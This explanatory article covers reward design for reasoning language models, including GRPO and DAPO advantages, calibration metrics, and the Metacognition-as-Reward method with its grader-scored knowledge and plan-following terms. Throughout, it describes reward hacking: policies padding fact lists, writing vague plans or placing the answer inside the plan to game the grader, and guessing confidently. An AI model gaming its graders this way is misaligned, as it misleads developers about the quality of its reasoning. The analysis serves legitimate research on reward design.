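# Metacognitive Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models

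## What outcome-only training rewards and what metacognition adds

A metacognitive reward is a training score that depends on how a language model handles its own reasoning, not just on whether its answer is right. A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Developers usually improve this reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a scoring rule rates each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The standard score depends only on the final answer. In 2025 and 2026, researchers added scores for other things, such as whether the model states the knowledge a problem needs, follows its own plan, reports confidence that matches its accuracy, and stops or declines to answer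 at a sensible point. Most of their experiments use models with at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), which is small compared with commercial systems.

### Training on correct answers

Researchers call the model being trained the policy because they treat it as a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs. A rollout is one complete response from the policy, including its working and its answer. In outcome-only reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on the final answer. This is also called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) because a program can verify the answer by comparing a number with an answer key or running code against test cases.

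A widely used algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced. The policy produces a group of rollouts for the same question, and a scorer gives each rollout a reward. The algorithm then computes each rollout's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

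Suppose the policy answers one question eight times and gets it right three times. The rewards are three 1s and five 0s, with a mean of 3/8 = 0.375 and a standard deviation of √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ 1.29, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77.

Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable in their context and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. Clipping removes the benefit of changing a token's probability beyond a set limit in a single update, commonly 20% either way, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

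The algorithm reinforces a success more strongly the rarer it is. With one correct rollout in eight, the lone success has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure has −0.38. With seven correct, each success has an advantage of 0.38 and the lone failure has −2.65. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University among others, describes a variant of GRPO that keeps this advantage but changes other parts of training. DAPO discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples more questions until the batch is full. It raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, because at 0.2 a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one update, which holds back unusual but useful continuations. It also averages over tokens instead of rollouts, so that each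 token counts equally however long its rollout is, and phases in the penalty for exceeding the length limit. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 30% after training with plain GRPO and 50% with all the changes. Discarding the uninformative groups was the last change added, and it raised the score from 42% to 50%.

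In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed how much a reward for correct answers can improve a model. They took a pretrained model, skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions, and trained it with GRPO on 16 rollouts per question. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The rollouts grew longer and came to include checks, reconsidered steps and alternative approaches, although the reward contained no term for any of these.

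That result is a good reason to doubt that metacognition needs its own reward. If checking leads to more correct answers, then training on correct answers should produce checking. Guo and colleagues also avoided using a neural network to score the reasoning, because in long training runs the policy tends to find outputs that score well without being good, a failure known as reward hacking. An answer key is much harder to exploit. Rewarding the quality of the reasoning therefore makes reward hacking more likely if another language model has to judge that quality.

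There are still reasons to reward more than the final answer. In *DeepSeekMath*, a 1.3-billion-parameter model did better on two mathematics benchmarks when a learned model scored every reasoning step than when only the outcome was rewarded. The paper also reports that reinforcement learning made the policy's majority answer over many attempts correct more often, but did not increase the share of problems it solved at least once in those attempts.

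### The incentive to guess

A reward of 1 or 0 reduces a rollout that may be thousands of tokens long to a single bit. In the earlier group of eight, two of the three correct rollouts might contain a sound derivation and the third a lucky guess, yet all three get an advantage of 1.29. Of the five wrong rollouts, one might be a good derivation with a slip in the last line. In another, the model might admit that it has found no solution, and in the other three it might confidently give false answers. All five get −0.77, so the update discourages admitting ignorance as strongly as it discourages confident errors. If the lucky guess had been the only correct answer in the group, its advantage would have been 2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight under this reward.

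*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) argues that training with a binary reward encourages overconfident guessing. If a guess has probability *q* of being right, its expected reward is *q*, while declining to answer earns 0. Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward whenever *q* is above zero, and it never earns less than abstaining. DAPO scores a wrong answer −1 instead of 0, but this doesn't change the incentive because an abstention also scores −1. The normalized advantages are again 1.29 and −0.77. To discourage guessing, a reward has to score a wrong answer below an abstention.

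Benchmarks also reward guessing when they grade answers only as right or wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives no marks for a blank. It describes two hypothetical models that are otherwise similar, one that signals uncertainty correctly and never fabricates, and one that always guesses when unsure. The second model scores higher on such a benchmark. The same team's later journal article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives a real example. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy score was slightly lower. This evidence concerns how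 developers grade and select finished models, so it supports the argument about the training reward only by analogy, although the scoring arithmetic is the same.

The strength of the incentive to guess depends on the questions. A blind guess succeeds a quarter of the time on a four-option question, but only once in a thousand on an AIME problem, whose answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. DAPO rewrote its training problems to have whole-number answers so that a program could check them easily, and in many cases that also leaves less room for luck. But few guesses are blind, since a partial derivation can narrow the options a good deal. Even when a guess is very unlikely to succeed, abstaining earns nothing, so outcome-only training never gives the policy a reason to learn to abstain.

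The loss of information is clearest when every rollout in a group fails. In a group of eight, one rollout may have identified the right method and another may have correctly reported that it was stuck, but outcome-only training gives both the same reward as nonsense. DAPO discards the whole group. A reward that scored something besides the answer could still rank the rollouts.

### Metacognition in psychology and in machine learning

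Much of what the binary reward leaves out is what psychologists study as metacognition. The term goes back to John Flavell. *Metacognition as Reward* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites his 1979 work for the idea of "cognition about cognition" and follows Schraw and Dennison (1994) in dividing metacognition into metacognitive knowledge and metacognitive regulation.

In psychology, metacognitive knowledge is what people know about their own thinking, about kinds of task and about strategies. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) divides this knowledge into declarative, procedural and conditional. A student who knows that she mixes up permutations and combinations has declarative knowledge of herself as a learner. Knowing how to check a count with a tree diagram is procedural, and knowing when the diagram is worth the time is conditional. Metacognitive regulation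 includes planning her work on a problem, watching her progress, changing course, and afterwards judging how well the approach worked.

Metacognition can also be described as a loop between monitoring and control, an account usually credited to Nelson and Narens (1990). Monitoring is self-assessment, such as sensing that an answer looks wrong. Control is acting on that assessment, such as working the problem again. Either part can fail, because a student may miss the error or may sense it and hand in the paper anyway. Biased self-assessment can also lead to poor decisions. Liu and colleagues note that weak students often overestimate their abilities and prepare too little, while underconfident students may put their effort in the wrong places.

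A designer of rewards can aim at several separate abilities here, and it helps to keep them apart.

One part of metacognition is knowing what a task requires. Before it reasons about a clinical case, the policy might list the relevant definitions, rules and exceptions. Chen and colleagues reward such lists and call their content "metacognitive knowledge", though the term means something rather different in psychology. A list of drug interactions is knowledge about drugs, and a policy could recite it in full without showing whether it can apply it.

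Another metacognitive skill is estimating how likely one's answer is to be right. The policy gives a probability with its answer, and the reward depends on how well that probability matches the outcome. This is a form of monitoring, and it doesn't require judging which facts the problem needed.

The last is acting on such knowledge, whether it concerns the task or one's own chances. Examples are following a plan, checking a doubtful step, looking up a missing fact, and stopping and declining to answer. Good monitoring does not guarantee such action. Liu and colleagues review studies in which models predicted their own success better than chance, or carried usable information about it in their internal activity, and still did not adapt their behaviour. In one case a probe (a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity) improved decisions about when to use a tool, but the researchers,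 rather than the model, connected the signal to the decision.

Machine-learning papers use the word "metacognitive" for all of these abilities and for looser ones. Liu and colleagues find that the term has had no agreed definition since it caught on in 2023. One group they cite means the ability to judge competence from internal representations, another means the ability to maintain performance by switching strategy when constraints change, and many mean only that a model reviews and revises its output. The ambiguity matters when reading results, because a reward for listing relevant facts may raise accuracy without making the policy's stated confidence more trustworthy.

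The evidence in the survey suggests that outcome-only training may not produce metacognition by itself, although the DeepSeek-R1 results might suggest otherwise. In one study, on digit-manipulation tasks, long reasoning improved performance but made it harder for models to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Another found that DeepSeek-R1 could not keep track of the length of its own reasoning. Liu and colleagues add that reflective passages often have little effect on a model's confidence. These tests are narrow, and a checking step can catch an error whether or not it changes the model's confidence, but the results suggest that accurate self-monitoring and text that looks like self-monitoring can develop separately.

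### Measuring confidence

Common measures of whether a model's confidence is accurate differ in important ways. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are correct.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far stated confidence is from actual accuracy. To compute it, one groups the answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, weighting each group by its size. A perfect score is 0. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), averaged over all answers. Lower is again better, and some researchers also use this quantity as a reward. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the confidence values, not their size.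 It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.

Take ten answers, six right and four wrong, and four ways of attaching confidence to them.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on all ten | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 100% on all ten | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
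| 95% on the six right, 85% on the four wrong | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 90% on five right; 30% on one right and the four wrong | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.92 |

The model in the top row is perfectly calibrated, since it assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. But because its confidence never varies, it can't help a user identify the four wrong answers. The third model has the opposite fault. Its confidence is far too high, but a user who learned to treat 85% as a warning would catch every error. The last model is the most useful of the four to someone who takes the numbers at face value, yet ECE alone would rank it below the first. The Brier score correctly ranks it best because it penalizes both confidence that is too high or too low and poor separation between right and wrong answers. Because it combines the two, a Brier score alone does not show which fault a model has.

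All of these patterns occur in practice. Damani and colleagues used an outcome-only reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on a modified version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs from many of the questions, so a sensible model should be unsure fairly often. The trained policy was right 63.0% of the time, with an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that claimed 100% confidence on every question, as in the second row of the table, would get the same values, because its ECE and Brier score would both equal its error rate. On six other datasets, accuracy averaged 53.9%, and ECE and Brier score were both 0.46, again equal to the error rate.

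The researchers also tried to recover confidence from the same policy in two other ways. A linear probe on its final layer had an ECE of only 0.10 but an AUROC of 0.55, so it was close to the uninformative 60% model. The average probability that the policy assigned to its answer tokens was badly inflated, with an ECE of 0.36, but its AUROC of 0.72 meant it separated right answers from wrong ones much better than chance. The policy therefore contained some information about its own errors that was essentially absent from its stated confidence.

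Liu and colleagues point out that AUROC also has a weakness, because it mixes the quality of a model's self-assessment with its skill at the task. Psychologists handle this by dividing a statistic called meta-d′ by d′, which measures task skill on the same scale. A ratio of 1 means the confidence ratings use all the information that went into the answers. The method usually needs a restricted format such as two-way choices, so it is awkward to apply to open-ended mathematics.

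On these measures, the evidence that outcome-only training damages calibration is mixed. In the training that Damani and colleagues ran, ECE on HotpotQA itself improved from 0.53 in the base model to 0.37, because accuracy rose by 23 percentage points while confidence stayed near its ceiling. On the other datasets, accuracy barely moved and ECE worsened from 0.40 to 0.46. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports more direct evidence of harm. When Qwen3-8B was trained with GRPO, its average confidence rose, and the paper's measure of overconfidence on AIME 2024 increased from 0.312 to 0.362 even as reasoning accuracy improved, though this is a modest change in one model on a benchmark of thirty problems.

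*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) states the general view more strongly, claiming that models trained with RLVR are systematically overconfident and that rewarding correctness does not produce calibration. The experiments support the second claim well, but leave more doubt about how much of the overconfidence training causes, because the base model in the HotpotQA experiment was badly overconfident before reinforcement learning.

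## How the knowledge and regulation rewards are computed

Metacognition-as-Reward (MaR), Chen and colleagues' method, gives each rollout separate scores for how much of the required knowledge it states, how well it carries out its own plan, and whether its answer is right. A grader, a second and usually much larger language model, assigns the three scores. Scoring depends on every rollout following a fixed layout and every training question having a list of the knowledge it requires.

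### The rollout format

Chen and colleagues add the same instructions to every question. Following these instructions, the policy first writes a numbered list of the knowledge it predicts the task will need, such as facts, definitions, rules, procedures and exceptions. It then writes a plan in short steps and solves the problem using the list and the plan. If it gets stuck, is uncertain, or finds that the list lacks something important, it opens a section called LOOKBACK, where it names the missing information and writes down what it has recalled or derived. Finally, it checks that its answer uses the knowledge and follows the plan, and gives the answer. The list, the plan and any LOOKBACK go inside one pair of tags, and the answer goes inside another.

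Each knowledge item should be a single fact, so that the grader can easily match it against the required ones. The policy doesn't always do this. Chen and colleagues show a training rollout on a multiple-choice question about what happens when diethyl ether meets sodium metal (nothing, because ether has no hydrogen atom that sodium can readily displace). The policy wrote four numbered items with nineteen bullet points under them. It also opened a LOOKBACK, asked whether sodium ever breaks ether apart, and concluded that the exceptions didn't matter here. This was a reasonable last check, but it didn't serve LOOKBACK's intended purpose of filling a gap, because nothing was missing from the list.

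### Gold knowledge units

Chen and colleagues call the required facts gold knowledge units. They take their questions from two collections, one with 20,166 medical questions and one with 20,625 scientific questions. Every question has a reference answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) assembled both collections in *Rubrics as Rewards*, where they used them for a different reward.

GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, read each question with its reference answer and wrote the units. It was instructed to work mainly from the question, to use the reference answer only as a guide to what was relevant, and not to split that answer into bullet points. Each unit had to state one self-contained, reasonably specific fact. Together, the units had to cover everything needed to solve the problem, with little overlap. GPT-5.1 could also reject a question if it or its reference answer seemed wrong, ambiguous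 or malformed. The final training set has about 32,000 questions.

One of them describes a one-year-old child with short stature, lethargy, constipation and a goitre, which is an enlarged thyroid gland. Blood tests show low T4, a hormone that the thyroid makes, and high TSH, a hormone that stimulates the thyroid. The question asks for the most likely diagnosis. The reference answer is congenital hypothyroidism due to dyshormonogenesis, an inborn defect in making thyroid hormone. GPT-5.1 wrote five units, which in shortened form are:

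1. In primary hypothyroidism, T4 is low and TSH is high because the usual negative feedback fails.
2. A goitre in a child with hypothyroidism means that thyroid tissue is present and enlarged, not absent or in the wrong place.
3. Dyshormonogenesis is an inborn defect in making thyroid hormone and typically causes hypothyroidism with a goitre.
4. Signs of hypothyroidism in young children include lethargy, constipation and poor growth.
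5. A missing or misplaced thyroid usually causes hypothyroidism without a goitre.

Unit 3 is the diagnosis itself, so to include it in the opening list, the policy must already have identified dyshormonogenesis, at least as a candidate. The knowledge reward therefore overlaps with the correctness reward, despite the instruction not to break up the reference answer. A policy could, however, state units 1 and 4 without having identified which kind of hypothyroidism the child has.

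GPT-5.1 could reject bad questions, but some remained. The other training example in the paper asks how mutations can produce new organs and asks for examples of vestigial organs, which have lost most of their original function. The only mechanism in the reference answer is mutations with large effects, and it lists webbed feet as a vestigial organ, although most animals with webbed feet swim with them. GPT-5.1's nine units are more accurate. They attribute new organs mainly to the accumulation of many mutations, and their examples of vestigial organs include the appendix and the tailbone. A rollout that stated all nine units and answered accordingly would earn the full knowledge reward, but a grader that compared its answer strictly with the reference could mark it wrong.

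### Five grades and three rewards

In the main experiments, the grader is Qwen3.5-397B, an Alibaba model with 397 billion parameters, and the policies are Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. For each rollout, the grader reads the gold units, the reference answer and the policy's full output, and returns values for *k*, *r*, *a*, *s* and *c*. The other two symbols in the formulas are *n*, which is fixed for each question, and *λ*, which is the same for all questions.

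| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | number of gold units for the question | 5 in the thyroid example |
| *k* | gold units that appear in the opening knowledge list | 0 to *n* |
| *r* | gold units missing from that list that appear in LOOKBACK | 0 to *n* − *k* |
| *a* | how well the rollout carries out its own plan | 0 to 1 |
| *s* | 1 if the policy bypassed its own plan to reach the answer, otherwise 0 | 0 or 1 |
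| *λ* | size of the penalty for such a shortcut | set to 0.3 |
| *c* | 1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0 | 0 or 1 |

The formulas are simple:

knowledge reward = (*k* + *r*)/*n*

regulation reward = *a*(1 − *λs*)

total reward = knowledge reward + regulation reward + *c*

Under the grader's prompt, a unit counts if the rollout expresses the same content in other words, but a vague or partial match does not count. If the knowledge list is missing, *k* is 0. For *a*, the prompt describes anchor values of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, from full execution of the plan down to none, and allows values in between when no anchor fits. The grader should set *s* to 1 only on clear evidence that the policy jumped to its answer, and a short response alone is not enough. The grader may use the reference answer only to decide *c*.

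Take the child with the goitre again, with invented grades, since Chen and colleagues print none for this question. Suppose the policy's opening list covers units 1, 2 and 4, and its LOOKBACK recovers unit 5. It mentions dyshormonogenesis only in the final answer, where it earns nothing towards *k* or *r*. The answer is right and mostly fits the plan, but the policy skipped the comparison of causes that it had planned, and the grader flags a shortcut. The grades are *k* = 3, *r* = 1, *a* = 0.75, *s* = 1 and *c* = 1:

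knowledge reward = (3 + 1)/5 = 0.8

regulation reward = 0.75 × (1 − 0.3 × 1) = 0.525

total reward = 0.8 + 0.525 + 1 = 2.325

The maximum is 3. Without the shortcut flag, the total would be 2.55, so the flag lowers it by 0.225, slightly more than one gold unit. The flag can lower the total by at most 0.3, and it has no effect if *a* is already 0.

A gold unit is worth 0.2 here but only 0.11 in the question about vestigial organs, which has nine units, so the value of stating a fact depends on how finely GPT-5.1 happened to divide the question. Within a question, all units count equally. Listing the symptoms of hypothyroidism earns as much as stating that a goitre makes a missing gland unlikely, although the second fact is more useful for settling the diagnosis.

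Because the three rewards are added, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. A rollout that states all five units and follows its plan exactly but reaches the wrong diagnosis scores 2, while one that gives the right diagnosis with no list and no plan scores about 1. Outcome-only training would rank the second rollout higher. Chen and colleagues compute advantages from these totals by comparing eight rollouts per question, as in *DAPO*.

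Even the correctness reward relies on the grader's judgement. The reference diagnosis in the thyroid example is a paragraph, so the grader has to decide whether a differently worded answer means the same thing. The grader could reasonably mark an answer of "congenital hypothyroidism" with no cause as either correct or incorrect.

### Coverage without a penalty for padding

The knowledge reward measures recall, the share of required facts that appear in the rollout. Irrelevant, repeated or incorrect statements don't lower it.

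The rollout about diethyl ether has all three faults. Several bullet points repeat that ethers lack the relevant kind of hydrogen, and one of the four numbered items only comments on what sort of exam question this is. The LOOKBACK attributes the breaking of ethers by lithium to a "Williamson-type" reaction, although the Williamson reaction makes ethers. None of these faults would change *k*, *r* or *n*. The policy still answered correctly, and MaR improved scores on most of the benchmarks in the paper, so such faults do not necessarily prevent the policy from learning something useful. But the formula does not reward the policy for keeping the list short or accurate.

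The only part of MaR's reward that directly discourages long responses is a penalty taken from DAPO, which applies only near the token limit. MaR limits responses to 4,096 tokens and has a buffer of 256, so under DAPO's formula the penalty is 0 up to 3,840 tokens and then decreases linearly to −1 at 4,096. A response of 3,968 tokens would lose 0.5. A policy could expand a 600-token response to 3,800 tokens without incurring the penalty, and its reward would rise if the extra text happened to include one more gold unit.

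Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, propose a reward that addresses this problem. They split a response into statements of about one sentence each and ask a grader whether each is necessary and factually correct. To judge necessity, they give every required item one credit and divide it equally among the statements that address the item. If five sentences make the same point, each gets a fifth of a credit. A sentence that helps with several items collects credit from all of them. The grader sets a threshold for the question, and statements below it count as unnecessary. Precision is the share of statements that are both necessary and correct. The reward combines precision *P* with recall *R*:

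reward = (1 + *β*²)*PR* / (*β*²*P* + *R*)

Here *β* sets how much recall matters relative to precision. At *β* = 1 the reward is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. Suppose one rollout covers four of the five thyroid units in five statements and another covers the same four in twenty, each with one useful statement per covered unit. MaR's knowledge reward is 0.8 for both. Precision is 4/5 = 0.8 for the first and 4/20 = 0.2 for the second, so with *β* = 1 their rewards are 0.8 and 0.32.

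The missing penalty had a large effect in experiments by Ryu and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on open-ended medical questions. When the reward measured only coverage, recall rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but precision fell from 46.6% to 25.5% and the average response became nearly four times as long. A separate grader that did not see the list of required items preferred the trained model's response to the original model's only 3.1% of the time. When the reward also included precision, recall reached 32.5%, precision rose to 53.2%, and the trained model won 68.0% of the comparisons. The damage from rewarding coverage alone was milder on science questions, where the trained model won 38.6% of its comparisons. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) had already reported that answers became longer and contained more incorrect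 claims as coverage improved.

These results don't transfer directly to MaR. The coverage-only reward had no separate term for a correct final answer, and it applied to the whole response, whereas MaR counts only what appears in the knowledge list and LOOKBACK. In MaR the policy can also lose the correctness reward if a false item leads to a wrong answer. This somewhat discourages harmful errors but does little to prevent padding that doesn't affect the answer. Chen and colleagues don't report how rollout length changed during training or how many of the listed facts were false, so it's hard to tell how much padding MaR produces.

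Adding a line to the grader's instructions would not be enough to fix the knowledge reward. Ryu and colleagues also tried adding two general requirements to the coverage reward, that every part of the response be necessary and that every claim be correct. Precision was still only 27.6%, and the win rate was 4.3%. The way the scores are combined also matters. When they used a plain average of precision and recall instead of the harmonic mean, recall dropped from 32.5% to 26.2% while precision rose by two points, because the policy could make up for low recall with high precision. MaR's plain sum would let the policy do the same if precision were added as a fourth term.

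Precision is also harder to grade than coverage. The grader Ryu and colleagues chose had a correlation with the majority verdict of three stronger models of 0.72 on whether a response met a requirement, 0.70 on factual correctness, and only 0.53 on whether a statement was necessary. They developed the method of dividing credits because of this last, lower correlation.

### Knowing a fact and knowing that one knows it

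Chen and colleagues describe metacognitive knowledge as awareness of information that is relevant, available or missing. The knowledge reward measures whether the policy can produce relevant information, not whether it can tell which of its facts are reliable or recognize when a fact is missing.

This encourages the policy to guess at individual facts, just as outcome-only training encourages it to guess at answers. Suppose the policy has only partly learned that a misplaced thyroid gland usually produces no goitre. Stating this may earn 1/*n*, and a false statement scores no worse than omitting the fact or expressing uncertainty. The policy could even state both this claim and its opposite, since the grader's prompt has no rule about contradictory items.

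LOOKBACK looks more like real self-monitoring because the policy has to name a gap before filling it, but the reward depends only on the content it fills in. A fact recovered in LOOKBACK earns the same reward as one in the opening list. A policy could skip LOOKBACK and lose nothing if its list was complete, or use it as a second list and be rewarded for whatever it had missed. It would gain nothing for correctly identifying what it needed but could not recall, though for a user that is one of the more valuable things a model could report.

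The formula is useful in that it rewards recalling relevant facts before answering. A policy that lists units 2 and 5 can more easily reason from the goitre to the diagnosis. But a reward that tested the policy's self-knowledge would have to depend on whether the policy could distinguish facts it had learned from claims it was making up.

### Following a plan that the policy wrote

The regulation reward scores how well the policy keeps to the plan it wrote, without comparing that plan to an outside standard. GPT-5.1 wrote a suggested approach to each question along with the gold units, but Chen and colleagues did not use it in training.

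This gives the policy an incentive to write vague plans. For the thyroid question, a careful policy might plan to confirm hypothyroidism from the blood tests, use the goitre to decide whether the gland is present, compare inherited with dietary causes, and then choose. If its answer never mentions dietary causes, the grader might set *a* to 0.75. Another policy might plan only to consider the symptoms and select the best diagnosis. Almost any answer follows that plan, so the same answer could earn an *a* of 1. The vaguer plan would earn an extra 0.25, which is more than one gold unit is worth. A bad plan can also earn full marks if the answer follows it.

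A policy can also put the answer in the plan. In the ether rollout, the fifth and last step is to conclude that "Nothing happens" is correct, so the final answer matches the plan almost automatically. Chen and colleagues tell the policy to write short steps that it can execute, but no term in the reward depends on whether the steps are specific or useful. The correctness reward may encourage good plans indirectly, if they lead to more right answers, but it doesn't favor a detailed plan over a vague one when both lead to the right answer.

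Psychologists also count changing plans as part of metacognitive regulation, but the reward may discourage it. Suppose the policy plans to use one method, finds halfway through that it doesn't apply, and solves the problem another way. The final answer no longer follows the stated plan, so under MaR *a* should fall. LOOKBACK lets the policy add missing knowledge, but the format has no section for revising the plan.

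It is also unclear what *a* measures. In the main text, Chen and colleagues define it as the consistency between the policy's reasoning and its plan. The grader prompt they print uses a narrower definition, under which the grader must compare only the final answer with the plan. If they used that prompt in training, the narrower definition determined the reward.

The difference matters because a final answer may show very little of the reasoning behind it. The one-word answer "dyshormonogenesis" fits any sensible plan for the thyroid question, so it doesn't show whether the policy took any of the planned steps. In the ether rollout, the answer includes an explanation, which gives the grader more to compare with the plan. But the policy writes this explanation after reaching its conclusion, and it can earn a high *a* by making the explanation resemble the plan.

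In the worked example, the invented grades combine an *a* of 0.75 with a shortcut flag. This makes sense under the prompt's definition, since the answer can fit the plan even if the policy skipped some of the steps. Under the definition in the text, skipping steps should already have lowered *a*. If the grader had therefore set *a* to 0.25 and kept the flag, the regulation reward would be 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175 and the total 1.975, which is 0.35 lower than before. Under the prompt's definition, the shortcut flag is the main check on the reasoning itself, but it is crude because it can only leave the regulation reward unchanged or cut it by 30%.

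### Comparison with rubrics as rewards

MaR is easier to assess beside the method for which Gunjal and colleagues originally built the training questions. They gave each question a rubric, which is a checklist of things a good response should do. In one version of their method, a grader decides whether the response meets each item and the reward is a weighted share:

rubric reward = (total weight of the items met) / (total weight of all items)

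Each item's category sets its weight: 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls to avoid. In another version, which did better overall, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues point out that outcome-only training is the special case with one item, a correct answer. MaR's knowledge reward has the same form, with *n* items of equal weight.

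MaR saves little human labour compared with rubrics like those in these two collections, although Chen and colleagues present it as a way to avoid hand-crafted rubrics for individual questions. In both methods, a capable model writes a separate list for each question. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the science ones. Both used the question and the reference answer, as GPT-5.1 later did for the gold units. Gunjal and colleagues asked for 7 to 20 items per question and got 7.5 on average.

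MaR's knowledge list takes somewhat less design work than a rubric. A rubric writer has to decide what matters in a response, including its style, completeness and safety, and how much each item should count. MaR's list contains only units of knowledge, all weighted equally. The regulation reward needs no question-specific material because the policy supplies the plan. This makes it the most general part of MaR, but also leaves it without an independent standard.

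MaR may lose little by using equal weights. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with several versions of their rubrics and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors. The score was 37.2% with the full rubrics and 38.8% without the categories that set the weights. Removing the pitfalls, which are the rubrics' negative items, made no difference, which suggests that MaR also loses little by not having them. In their example of a patient who needs sodium bicarbonate, the pitfall is failing to mention the risk of overcorrection, so it is effectively another requirement for content. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that a model writing a rubric has trouble predicting another model's mistakes.

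MaR still depends on reference answers, and another of their comparisons suggests that access to these answers matters more than whether a human or a model writes the list. Training with machine-written rubrics scored 35.9% when the model writing them had seen a reference answer and 32.0% when it had not. Training with human-written rubrics scored 34.8%. If the same holds for gold units, a list by GPT-5.1 may be about as good as an expert's on questions with trustworthy answers, but MaR would be harder to extend to questions that lack such answers.

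They also tried a truly general rubric, with the same four criteria for every question: correct information, a complete answer, concision and practical helpfulness. It did worse than rubrics written for each question. This is a reason to doubt that MaR would work as well without its lists, even though its categories of knowledge and regulation are general.

The lists are written once, but grading continues throughout training. Chen and colleagues trained for 270 steps with 224 questions per batch and eight rollouts per question, which comes to about 484,000 gradings by a model with 397 billion parameters. Rubrics as rewards also requires grading throughout training, although Gunjal and colleagues used a cheaper grader, GPT-4o-mini.

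A rubric can also require the policy to use its knowledge, whereas a gold unit requires only that the policy state it. The bicarbonate question concerns a 65-kilogram patient with a base deficit, a measure of excess acid in the blood, of 40 milliequivalents per litre. The rubric requires the response to calculate 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents and then recommend only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. Under MaR, a policy could earn the full knowledge reward by listing the formula and the warning without using either. If it planned to recommend all 780 and then did so, it could also earn the full regulation reward. Only the correctness reward would reflect the overdose, so the rollout could still score 2 out of 3.

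## How the combined reward changes the trained policy

Adding the knowledge and regulation rewards to the correctness reward changes which rollouts training reinforces. It can make a correct rollout less likely and a wrong one more likely. MaR still beat outcome-only training on nearly all the science and medical benchmarks where Chen and colleagues compared the two. Their experiments don't show how much of the gain comes from metacognition.

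### Four rollouts, two rankings

Suppose the policy answers one question four times and the grader gives these invented scores:

| Rollout | Answer | Knowledge | Regulation | Total | Advantage, correctness only | Advantage, all three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.45 | +1.00 | −0.30 |
| B | right | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.70 | +1.00 | +1.44 |
| C | wrong | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.80 | −1.00 | +0.19 |
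| D | wrong | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.70 | −1.00 | −1.34 |

Outcome-only training reinforces A and B equally and suppresses C and D equally. With all three rewards, the mean total is 1.66 and the standard deviation is 0.72. Training now suppresses A, which has the right answer but a total below the mean, and reinforces C, which has the wrong answer but a total above it.

This may be an improvement if A is a lucky guess and C is a good derivation with an error in the last line, because the policy then has more to learn from C. But A could also be a short, sound answer that omits the list of known information, and C's score could come from a padded list and a vague plan. The algorithm also gives every token in C the same positive advantage, including the tokens that state the wrong answer.

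Such reversals are easier to produce than the example suggests. Let *p* be a rollout's knowledge reward plus its regulation reward, *m* the group's mean value of *p*, and *f* the fraction of the group that is right. A correct rollout scores *p* + 1 and the group averages *m* + *f*, so training suppresses a correct rollout when

*m* − *p* > 1 − *f*

and reinforces a wrong one when

*p* − *m* > *f*

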